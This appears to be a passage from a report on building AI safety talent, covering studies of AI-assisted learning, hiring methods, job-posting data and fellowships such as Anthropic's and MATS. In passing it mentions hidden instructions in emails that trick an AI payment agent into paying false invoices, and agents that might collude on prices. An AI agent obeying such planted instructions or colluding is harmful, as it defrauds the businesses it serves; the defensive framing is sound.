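The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check what an AI system has written. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the typical AI user ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors helped people learn. This is plausible, since people had to understand how Trio works to fix some of them, but the experiment did not test it separately.

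Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
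| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

People who used AI to understand the code did about as well as those without AI, which suggests that AI assistance need not prevent learning. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may already have been better at learning.

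The setting probably made participants less careful than they would be at work. They received a flat $150 and instructions to finish as fast as possible, and they might never need Trio again. An engineer who has to maintain the code next month has more reason to ask how it works. But Shen and Tamkin expected the loss to be greater with AI agents, which can complete a task with much less human involvement.

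Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent of this kind in a study where 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while others used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic pieces of code, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The researchers measured how well the students understood their own code, which is not quite the same as learning a general skill.

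The students with the agent worked faster and produced more accurate code, but they did much worse on questions about that code (d > 0.8). Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features using only the chatbot. The students who had used the agent did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. They did worse after the researchers adjusted for this difference.

With the agent, students who knew little about web programming submitted code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but they understood it less well. This should worry a mentor who judges a project by the finished code. Students also preferred the agent even though they reported understanding less, so people who are free to choose their tools may well choose the one that teaches them less.

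### How much to leave to the learner

In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) distinguishes deciding what to do from doing the thinking. An engineer can choose the project, tools and schedule and still leave all the thinking to AI.

Fan reviews several relevant trials, mostly from outside AI companies. In one trial of about 1,000 high-school students, Bastani and colleagues gave some of them an AI tutor for mathematics. It raised their practice scores by 48%, but in a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss in the exam. Students who could get solutions whenever they liked therefore learned less than those whose tutor gave only hints.

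Liu and colleagues found a similar result in trials with 1,222 participants. People who had used AI did worse once they lost access to it (d ≈ 0.42), and most of the harm was among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite overall. In their trial with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. But the gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they had to work without it. This pattern matches Shen and Tamkin's findings about which uses go with learning.

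People can also have too little guidance. In a trial with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues found that the odds of students revising their work were about three times as high when they received direct advice as when they received questions that only prompted them to reflect. Students can revise without learning, but a beginner who doesn't know what to do with a question is unlikely to learn much from it.

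The most encouraging result is from a trial by Kumar and colleagues with 968 people. Participants practised empathetic communication themselves, while AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

None of these trials randomly assigned how much thinking people did for themselves, so Fan considers this a strong but unproven explanation for what they learned. Most participants were students or other novices who used AI for a short time, and an experienced engineer on a three-month placement might respond differently.

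Still, the evidence is good enough to guide a small project. The engineer studying AI suppliers could let AI write the simulated supplier's web page, because building web pages is not the skill they want to learn. They would write the test plan alone, then ask AI to criticise it. At the end, the mentor could break something in the simulation and ask the engineer to find the fault without AI.

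## Hiring people who already have the skills

A six-week project can teach an engineer how one kind of attack works, but it can't replace ten years of protecting payment systems. If the shop company now wants its agent to log in to the shops' bank accounts and pay suppliers directly, it needs somebody who can design defences against an outsider taking control of the agent and emptying those accounts.

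A company has good reason to hire when a skill takes years to acquire, when it needs the skill soon, or when nobody inside can teach it. The payment defences meet all three conditions. Hiring someone to interpret a fairness measure is unnecessary if a colleague already knows how and has an afternoon to teach it.

Hiring takes time too, which managers may forget when they compare it with training:

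time until a new hire is useful = search + notice period + time to learn the company's systems

If the search takes three months, the notice period takes two and the new hire needs another two to learn the job, the company waits seven months. A course that takes four months to write and teach would be faster. Hiring is still faster for a skill that takes years to learn, but the company has to delay the payment feature or pay a contractor in the meantime.

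### Defining the role

A job advert can start from the tasks that the needs analysis found nobody could do. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* role, for example, grew out of its new work placing researchers inside frontier developers, where they investigate incidents and test how well the companies monitor their own AI agents.

The next step is to separate what a new hire must know on the first day from what they can learn later. When METR (2026) advertised for an engineer to run its cloud systems, it required at least eight years of cloud infrastructure experience but listed familiarity with AI safety only as a bonus. The shop company could do the same. Its new security engineer must already know how to stop one stolen password from opening every account, but can learn in a few weeks how hidden instructions in an email trick an AI agent.

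80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) provides some support for this approach. The careers advice organisation surveyed 38 leaders of groups that work on AI risk. Several thought that a talented person, or someone with one to three years in a relevant field, could learn enough about AI from a short course or fellowship to get a job, except in technical AI research.

Every extra requirement also shrinks the pool of candidates. If one security engineer in ten has worked on payments, one in ten knows AI agents and one in ten has managed a team, only one in a thousand meets all three requirements, assuming they are unrelated. The company would probably do better to require the payments experience and teach the rest.

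### What hiring managers reported in 2025

MATS trains people in AI safety research under experienced mentors. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. John Teichman, who conducted all the interviews, describes the resulting report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Most of the interviews concerned technical research, so less evidence supports the findings on governance. MATS also has a stake in the subject, because it trains junior researchers whom these organisations might hire.

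The main problem was a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Plenty of talented juniors want to enter the field, but a senior researcher can supervise only a few of them before the quality suffers, and more funding doesn't change that. Organisations therefore look for people who can work almost alone from the start, most of whom are already senior. Some larger organisations, however, had people free to supervise but couldn't hire because of internal limits on headcount.

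Other sources also suggest that employers want people who need little help. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers had the most trouble finding people who could own and lead work independently. The *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. About 46% had an explicitly senior title, and only 6% were clearly open to people early in their careers. Most of the other titles didn't indicate seniority, so some of those jobs may also have been open to beginners.

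The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey emphasised different gaps. They had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI. A company that hires only researchers may therefore lack people to run it.

### Research jobs and production jobs

The people MATS interviewed described safety research and production work at frontier developers as separate jobs. Researchers try out new ideas. Production engineers build the ones that work into a product that millions of people use, and have to avoid making it worse in other ways. For example, a researcher might train a model to refuse requests for malware. The production engineer then has to make sure the model still helps a student fix an ordinary program.

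Production jobs require software engineering skills that people usually learn over years in industry. The companies fill many of these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the internal systems. An outsider with a good research record may therefore have a better chance of getting a research post, especially if they have specific expertise such as testing language models.

For a production job, a company can thus combine hiring with training by hiring a strong engineer for ordinary product work, letting them learn the systems, and moving them to safety a year later. Airbus had a similar reason for building its data skills internally. This suits the shop company's refund and ordering software fairly well, but it would take too long for the payment defences.

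Interviewees also said that many technical candidates lacked experience working in large production codebases and coordinating with other teams. The skill they found hardest to develop was research taste, the ability to pick worthwhile research questions and scope them well. In governance, the main gap was direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how officials make policy. MATS doubts that people can learn this from reading alone, since much of it concerns timing and relationships.

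### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

MATS had asked similar questions in the winter and spring of 2024, when yams (a username), Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews with people in the field. They sorted researchers into three types, but warned that experienced people often fit more than one. The table combines their descriptions of these types with the expectations from the 2025 interviews.

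| Type | Main strength | A task at the shop company | Demand in early 2024 | Expected change in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Runs experiments quickly and learns from each result | Tries hundreds of false invoices on the agent | High at frontier developers and small safety groups | AI will do more of the routine work |
| Connector | Links theory and experiments, and opens new lines of research | Works out how two companies' agents might collude on prices, and how to test for it | Low, except for people with a strong record | More valuable within two years |
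| Amplifier | Manages people and projects, and explains the results | Gets testers, lawyers and engineers to agree on a fix | High at organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing |

In 2024, the safety teams at frontier developers had a long backlog of experiments, so they mostly wanted experienced iterators. In small safety groups, the founder was often already a connector, and the group needed people to pursue the founder's ideas. When asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, one interviewee complained that many such people "don't actually have very good ideas". As groups approached about 20 staff, they began to need amplifiers to manage people.

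In late 2025 the organisations still preferred iterators, but most of the technical ones expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the experiments. The interviewees in 2024 had disagreed about future needs. Replying to a comment on the 2025 report, Teichman said that MATS had not formally checked how well its earlier findings had held up. The two sets of interviews also used different questions and probably involved different people, which may explain some of the apparent change.

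The types are most useful to a company that is about to hire the same kind of person again. If the shop company already has four engineers who run tests quickly, but nobody reads their results for weeks, a fifth won't help much and the company needs an amplifier instead.

### Security skills, vacancies and pay

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyses adverts on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026, each tagged with the main skills. Of 645 adverts from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, 314 (48.7%) were tagged for information security, 39.2% for software engineering and 37.1% for research. A fifth were tagged for both security and software engineering. Interviews about research can give a different impression, that AI companies mostly need researchers.

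These shares cover only adverts that 80,000 Hours listed because they concerned AI safety or security, so they don't mean that half of all jobs at these companies involve security. The board also misses jobs that companies fill privately, and one advert can cover several posts. Still, security is a large part of what these companies look for in this area, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review by the same author, found very few programmes that develop people for AI security.

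Pay gives another indication of demand. Three adverts from 2026 offered the following annual salaries:

| Employer and role | Salary |
|---|---|
| METR, running evaluations | $286,000–$503,000 |
| METR, cloud infrastructure | $285,548–$428,581 |
| OpenAI, safety research in the Preparedness team | $295,000–$445,000 |

The top figure comes from METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. The OpenAI range comes from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*, a May report on a role that Business Insider had found. The researcher would study the risks of self-improving AI systems, including some that don't exist yet, and OpenAI especially wanted applicants who were "tasteful and strategic". Similar salaries do not mean similar total pay, because shares can be worth a great deal at a company like OpenAI, and METR, a non-profit,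 offers none.

METR still had trouble filling its posts. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the obstacle was finding talent, not money. METR had about 35 staff at the time. It has since secured commitments of around $71 million over six months.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) is more positive, mentioning strong interest from candidates, excellent new researchers, some from top PhD programmes, and several contractors who became permanent staff. Both accounts can be true, because METR has a very high standard and wants to grow fast, so it can hire good people and still find far fewer than it wants. A long-standing vacancy could mean that nobody suitable exists, or that the employer turned down people who would have done well.

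The shop company can't pay $500,000 and probably doesn't need to. Its payment defences require a good security engineer, and many work at banks and online retailers. It could also copy METR and start with a contractor, who can begin sooner and whose work the company can judge before offering a permanent job.

### Looking for talent at consulting firms

Companies may also find research skills outside the AI safety field. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) estimated how many people at consulting firms could do technical machine learning research. They looked for people who could build and train a language model from scratch, turn a research paper into working code and find out why a model misbehaves.

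The researchers screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine learning consulting, with about 3.27 million employees in total. They then used keyword searches and three AI models to sort employees' LinkedIn profiles. Their central estimate was 1,121 qualified people, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165.

The interval is so wide because such people are extremely rare. On 585 profiles that human reviewers had also rated, the combined method correctly identified 79% of the qualified people and wrongly accepted about 7.4% of the others. At that rate, it would wrongly accept about 240,000 of the 3.27 million people, over 200 times the final estimate. The researchers therefore couldn't simply count the accepted profiles. They started with an assumption about how common the skill was, from 10% of staff at the smallest firms to 0.1% at the largest, and adjusted it using the profiles.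 The same method found only nine researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 staff, which is obviously wrong. Schons and colleagues explain that Anthropic has a much higher share of researchers than the consulting firms they had set the assumptions for, and that they had only keyword counts for Anthropic.

A profile can't show whether someone is any good, so the researchers also ran a work trial in July and August 2025. They approached 97 companies, including some not on their list of consultancies. Twenty applied and eight took part, each supplying the equivalent of two full-time people for three days.

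Teams had to add an "unlearning" method, which removes chosen knowledge from a model, to an existing research codebase. The method worked in stages, and teams had to connect it to the code that tests whether the knowledge is really gone. They reported progress daily and submitted their code with a written report. Two machine learning researchers scored the work, giving 40% of the weight to technical correctness, 25% to experimental rigour, and 15% each to code quality and communication. Teams could earn up to 10% extra for new ideas.

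Three companies scored above 90% and received a recommendation, two received a conditional one, and three failed. The companies that passed could clearly do difficult technical work, but results from eight volunteers are weak evidence about other firms. Hourly rates ranged from $45 to $350, and two companies worked for free. At the paid rates, hiring two people for three eight-hour days would cost between about $2,200 and $16,800, which is cheap compared with a bad year-long contract.

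The researchers gave the same task to AI agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, eight times each. All the runs scored between 30% and 40%, so none passed. Models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025, so a company should not assume that today's agents would fail.

Even the capable firms preferred that someone outside the firm, such as a senior alignment researcher, decide what to study and what a good result would be. Consultants can therefore add people to do the work, but they also increase the demand for supervisors, whom the MATS interviewees already found scarce. The shop company could use a consultancy to build its payment defences only if somebody, perhaps a part-time adviser, told the consultants what to defend against.

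### Judging the candidates

METR tells applicants in *Member of Technical Staff, Research* that it evaluates them "primarily through work tests". The hiring process described in METR's *Careers* usually includes some combination of a coding test, paid take-home tasks, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person trial of about two days. An older form for registering general interest describes a trial of one to four weeks.

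Research on personnel selection, nearly all of it from outside AI, supports some of these steps. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined decades of studies that compared applicants' or employees' scores with their performance at work, mostly as rated by supervisors. The results are correlations, where 0 means a score does not predict performance and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly.

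Many of these estimates are lower than earlier ones because they adjust less for missing data. Employers can observe the performance only of people they hired, who tend to have similar, fairly high test scores. This makes a test look less useful than it is, so researchers adjust the correlation between scores and performance upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had often adjusted it too much. For example, a well-known 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter estimated the correlation for work samples at 0.54, while the newer estimate is 0.33.

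Correlations are hard to picture, so the last column of the table converts them. It shows how often the better scorer of two random applicants would also be the better worker, if scores and performance both follow a bell curve:

share = 1/2 + arcsin(correlation) ÷ π

| Method | Correlation with performance | Better scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 63% |
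| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Test of general cognitive ability | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | 52% |

Tossing a coin would give 50%, so even the best method makes many mistakes. The differences between the top few methods are also small compared with the variation between studies, and safety research may differ from the jobs in the sample. It makes more sense for a company to combine work samples and structured interviews, since they measure different things, than to drop work samples because structured interviews scored slightly higher.

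In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers mark each answer against an agreed scale. The shop company could ask, "A supplier phones at six in the evening to say that our agent has paid an invoice they never sent. What do you do in the first hour?" A strong candidate would stop further payments, contact the bank and preserve the logs, while a weak one would start by rewriting the agent's instructions. If nobody at the company knows enough to write the scale, it should pay an outside expert to write it and sit in on the interviews.

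Most of the studies behind the very low figure for experience compared people who could already do the job reasonably well. They suggest that an engineer with twelve years' experience won't necessarily beat one with eight, but they are a poor guide to whether someone with none could manage. The figure therefore doesn't necessarily contradict METR's demand for eight years with cloud systems. An employer should still be careful with such minimums, because a candidate with five excellent years might never apply.

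Many safety organisations put more trust in references. According to MATS, employers are most persuaded by having worked with the candidate themselves, or by a recommendation from someone whose standards they already know. A general academic reference counts for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They rely on these references because they can't spare supervisors to help a bad hire improve. This is also why they value fellowships, in which a mentor can observe someone for months.

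Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between ordinary reference checks and job performance at only 0.26. A frank opinion from a trusted colleague who supervised the candidate for three months could well be more accurate, but MATS did not check whether people hired this way performed better. Hiring this way also favours candidates who already know the right people. If the shop company considered only engineers whom its own staff could vouch for, it might miss the best fraud specialist at a nearby bank. It could ask every finalist's former supervisor the same specific questions, such as which mistakes the candidate caught that others had missed, and use the answers alongside the tests.

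Published work is another signal, and the leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey strongly advised job seekers to share their projects. This signal is less useful for security staff, who often can't publish what they do. In 2024, yams and colleagues suggested comparing iterators by their number of papers or code contributions, but these counts are less informative now that AI can write much of the code.

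Take-home tests have the same weakness. The shop company could let candidates use AI, give them an AI-written payment module with three serious flaws, and see which flaws they find. Senior engineers in the MATS interviews were better than juniors at noticing when AI had designed something badly, so this test resembles the work a senior hire would do.

### Which skills AI is taking over

A company will probably employ a new hire for several years, so it also has to guess which of their skills it will still need. Experiments with a clear goal are the easiest part of safety research to hand over to AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), AI agents worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic and reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas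 from 28 experienced researchers.

This is largely an iterator's work, and the agents did it very well. But people had already described the failures and worked out how to measure them, so the agents could tell whether each attempt had helped. Nobody has such a measure for a risk that the field has only just noticed.

AI is also speeding up research more broadly. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. That estimate also applies to tasks whose results are easy to measure.

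Judging which research is worth doing seems harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose one safety research proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it.

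With only 92 pairs, luck matters a lot. Someone who guessed every answer would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model in August barely showed that it could do better than guessing. The lower scores in November don't prove that newer models have worse judgement. The human figure is clearly better. But the labels are experts' opinions, and experts can be wrong about which research will turn out well.

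If people agree with the expert labels on only about three pairs in four, a good candidate will often disagree with the interviewer about a single proposal. An employer who wants to test research taste should use at least a dozen proposals, have two experts judge them separately beforehand, and consider the candidate's reasons.

The organisations that MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior staff for technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. When hiring for its payment defences, the shop company should therefore give less weight to how fast a candidate writes code and more to whether they can spot attacks that others miss.

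Hiring only people with that kind of judgement makes sense for one company, but if every company does it, they will spend less time supervising beginners this year and have even fewer people who can supervise later. Today's supervisors mostly learned by doing the routine experiments that AI now does. A company with two senior researchers might therefore still hire one beginner, let AI run the routine experiments, and have the beginner predict each result before seeing it.

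## Fellowships and residencies as a route to hiring

The main attraction of a fellowship is that a company can watch a beginner work for a few months before deciding whether to offer them a permanent job. The fellow learns to do safety research, and the company sees how they handle a failed experiment, which it couldn't learn from an interview.

Most fellowships follow the same pattern. Applicants describe their background and take tests, and the programme matches successful applicants with mentors. Each fellow spends several months on a project and publishes the result, usually as a paper. Some fellows then get a job offer.

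### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic launched its fellowship programme in December 2024, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Anthropic planned a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would not be its employees, and wanted each to be first or joint first author of a paper by the end. The programme now lasts four months and has had more than 200 fellows.

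For the groups starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered US fellows $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Applicants went through a reference check, technical tests, interviews and a discussion about research. They had to be fluent in Python programming, but they did not need a PhD or earlier work in machine learning.

Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. Anthropic lists subjects such as supervising highly capable models, resisting attacks, AI security and the possible welfare of models. In one project, fellows built AI agents that found flaws in blockchain contracts that a thief could use to steal $4.6 million. Another produced TASTE, the test of research judgement described earlier.

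Fellows mostly use models that anyone can download or pay to use. This makes it easier to publish their work, and the company doesn't have to open its internal systems to people who may leave in four months. However, fellows get less practice with the tools that permanent staff use.

### How many fellows stayed

Anthropic has published three sets of results, which differ in whom and what they count:

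| When | Fellows counted | Research | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | First cohort | 80% published papers | 40% joined |
| Advert with a January 2026 deadline | Previous cohorts | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% received an offer |
| Autumn 2026 | All fellows for research, past cohorts for jobs | Over 65% published work | Over 35% joined |

The December figures come from an Anthropic post, as reported in Blockchain News' *Anthropic Expands AI Fellowship*. If the first cohort was as small as planned, 40% of it was four to six people, and one person more or fewer would have changed the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. The autumn figures are more reliable because they cover many more fellows.

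Lower publication and hiring figures for recent fellows don't necessarily mean that Anthropic's fellowship programme got worse. Recent fellows have had less time to publish, and some people who receive an offer turn it down. Even a real fall in the hiring rate could mean that Anthropic expanded the programme faster than it created jobs.

The published rates also allow a rough estimate of the cost. Four months at the 2026 rates comes to about $65,000 in stipend and $60,000 in computing:

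cost per hire = $125,000 ÷ 0.35 ≈ $360,000

This estimate leaves out mentors' time and the cost of running the programme. It also counts the whole sum as a hiring cost, although nearly all fellows produce research for Anthropic and some take safety jobs elsewhere. For the shop company, which needs one security engineer and has little use for research papers, a fellowship would be an expensive way to recruit.

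### Schemes for senior people and other fields

The Fellows Program does little about the shortage of senior researchers. In autumn 2026, Anthropic invited applications for a Residency aimed at professors, technical founders and senior engineers from outside the field. Anthropic argues that research taste matters more and more, and that senior people in other quantitative fields often have it already. They still need to learn about AI, but that should take less time than developing research taste.

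Residencies last six weeks, three months or six months and pay $350,000 to $500,000 a year, pro rata. Residents work on problems that Anthropic researchers have outlined, with a mentor, access to frontier models and time set aside for study. Applications for this round closed on 22 November, so it is too early to know whether a physics professor can learn enough in six months to supervise others.

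Anthropic also recruits experts to test and improve its models' reasoning in their own fields. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* advert offers philosophers, economists, lawyers and others $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, during which they will use the company's internal evaluation tools. A parallel scheme for scientists and engineers follows a pilot with more than 20 fellows. According to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*, Anthropic now uses the pilot's tests and datasets in training Claude. Much of this work improves the model's capabilities, so not all of these fellows count as new safety staff.

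The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is closer to the Anthropic Fellows Program. OpenAI (2026) announced it in April as a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a stipend, computing support and a mentor, and must produce a substantial output such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They have no access to internal systems. The first group is still working, so there are no results to compare with Anthropic's.

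From April 2022, an older OpenAI scheme paid residents as full employees for six months while they worked with the company's teams on active projects. The scheme covered AI research and engineering in general, not just safety. It replaced two earlier programmes that had produced more than 20 full-time hires in three years, about one in six of the company's technical staff at the time. A young company can evidently recruit a large part of its technical staff this way, although OpenAI may have hired some of those people anyway.

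A company can also take part in an independent programme. Researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, mentor fellows at MATS. They can observe promising people for about three months while MATS handles applications, stipends and housing.

### MATS alumni and the competition for places

MATS has the longest public record of results. It reported in 2026 that it had trained 446 fellows over four years, that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security, and that around 10% had co-founded a start-up in the field.

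An earlier survey shows how such a figure can arise. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78% of respondents were doing alignment research or similar work, but only 72 people had replied, 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. The true share would be 36% if none of the others worked in the field and 90% if all of them did. It is probably nearer the upper end, but people with good news may be more willing to answer a survey.

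For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay used LinkedIn to look up 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS. Around 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. The search may have missed people who left the field, because they may not mention the fellowship on their profiles. Clay also had no formal definition of safety work and describes the result as a rough indication.

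Getting a place is hard. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives this breakdown:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
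| Applied to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Other programmes are even harder to get into. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from them in 2026. In *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, Larkin (2026) cites estimated acceptance rates of 1.6% for Anthropic's programme, from more than 2,000 applications, and about 20% for part-time remote programmes.

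These rates exaggerate how many people the field turns away, because the same person can apply to several programmes. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of five fellowships has about a 14% chance of getting at least one place. (In practice the chances are related, since a strong applicant tends to do well everywhere.)

### Would they have found jobs anyway?

A programme that picks 126 people out of 2,203 should have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Many of them could already program well, had published research and wanted to work in the field. To find the programme's effect, one has to subtract what would have happened to the same people without it:

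effect = share of fellows in safety jobs − share who would have had such jobs anyway

If 80% of fellows end up in safety jobs and 60% would have done so without the fellowship, it made the difference for 20 of every 100 fellows.

Nobody can observe the second share directly, but applicants who narrowly missed a place can provide a reasonable estimate of it. MATS put 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, all of whom a mentor's group had thought good enough to rank. Two years later, MATS could check where the offer-holders and the people on the waiting list who never got a place are working. If about 80% of the first group and 60% of the second had safety jobs, the 20-point gap would have a margin of error of roughly 14 points. Data from one cohort could therefore reveal a large effect but might easily miss a small one.

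The comparison would still be imperfect. Mentors ranked the fellows higher, so the fellows may have been slightly better to begin with. Many of the others will also have joined another fellowship or reapplied. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of about 2,200 applicants said they had applied before. The study would therefore partly measure MATS's advantage over the next programme, which is smaller than its advantage over no training.

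Places also affect people outside both groups. In a study of a national higher education system, Gandil found that ten extra places led 15 applicants to move, because each person who took one could free another. An extra place at MATS could similarly open one elsewhere for somebody who never applied to MATS. But if a fellow gets a job that a rejected applicant would otherwise have got, the comparison shows a gain for the fellow even though the field has gained nobody.

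A small lottery would be more convincing, with MATS tossing a coin when a mentor would be equally happy with either of two candidates. This would probably not weaken the cohort much, because it is hard to tell from applications which strong candidate will do better. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, everything known at the application stage explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings across three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. These figures cover only people who got in, so applications may still be a good way to rule out the weakest candidates.

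When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 credited the fellowship with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted satisfied alumni. New skills add to what the field can do, whereas a stronger résumé may only help one capable person get a job ahead of another. It can also help an employer find the right person sooner.

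### What a company learns in four months

The best argument for using a fellowship to select staff is that applications are a weak guide to how well people will do. An analysis by MATS (2026) found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got a place but had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated participants. Similarly, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that none of the information about applicants to combined medical and research degrees predicted how well they did on the course. A fellowship lets a company watch good candidates work when their applications don't show who will do better.

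Mentors' opinions also have limits. MATS asks mentors to rate fellows separately on subject knowledge, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The same analysis found that these ratings mostly rise and fall together, which suggests that mentors form one general impression and apply it to every rating. An employer would learn more by asking mentors for specific examples, such as an error the fellow found without help.

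Mentoring fellows takes a lot of senior researchers' time. A mentor who meets with a fellow for five hours a week spends about 85 hours over four months. If the company hires one fellow in three, each hire takes about 255 hours of mentoring, or more than six working weeks.

Hiring managers told MATS that supervisors are in short supply, yet plenty of researchers want to mentor. For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors applied to MATS and together asked for 223 fellows, when it expected to have room for 80. Both can be true because mentoring a fellow for twelve weeks while another organisation pays them is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years, and because not everyone who wants to mentor is good at it.

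A short project also reveals little about independence, the quality those hiring managers most wanted. If the mentor proposed the question and suggested how to get past each obstacle, a good paper shows only that the fellow can carry out someone else's plan. The company could test for independence by leaving the last month open and asking the fellow to choose the next experiment alone. A longer placement gives more evidence. Larkin describes a MATS Residency that pays researchers to pursue their own agenda for 6 to 24 months, with room for up to 30 people a year.

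Fellows who work outside a company's systems also get little practice with production code. For production jobs, a company could add a four-week paid work trial, similar to the longer trials METR has described. The shop company might give a candidate a copy of its payment system and ask them to add a spending limit, get the change through review and fix anything the change breaks.

A four-week trial is long enough to see how somebody deals with old code and with colleagues who disagree, which a two-hour test can't show. But a person with a job and children may not be able to take a month off for a post they might not get. A company that insists on the full four weeks could lose the experienced people it wants, so it could offer them a shorter or part-time trial.

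### New people or somebody else's staff

Company fellowships probably both increase the total supply of safety staff to some extent and help companies recruit people who would have worked on safety elsewhere.

Anthropic accepts people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity with no background in machine learning, and its Residency is explicitly for people changing fields. Some of these people would probably never have entered AI safety otherwise. Anthropic also says it has helped many fellows work on safety at other organisations, and anyone can read the fellows' published research.

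Companies can pay much more than their rivals for the same people. Anthropic's 2026 stipend was nearly $17,000 a month, while MATS offered $5,000 for its autumn programme, along with housing, meals and travel. At the senior level, Anthropic's Residency pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and the MATS Residency pays $155,000 to $285,000. A government institute hiring the same cybersecurity expert may struggle to match either.

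Suppose 35 of 100 fellows join the company, and that without the fellowship 15 of them would have stayed outside the field, 10 would have joined the company anyway and 10 would have gone to a non-profit or a government institute. The company has then gained 25 people, the field has gained 15 and other organisations have lost 10. The hiring rate would be 35% whatever the split. To estimate the split, a company could ask applicants which other jobs they are considering, then check where rejected applicants go.

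Clay found that most alumni in the field work at non-profits, which is mildly reassuring, but the finding mostly concerns independent fellowships, so it is weak evidence about schemes run by companies. Some alumni also go on to build more capable models. Clay put about 30 of the 647 at frontier developers outside explicit safety teams, and MATS's 2024 report included alumni who worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

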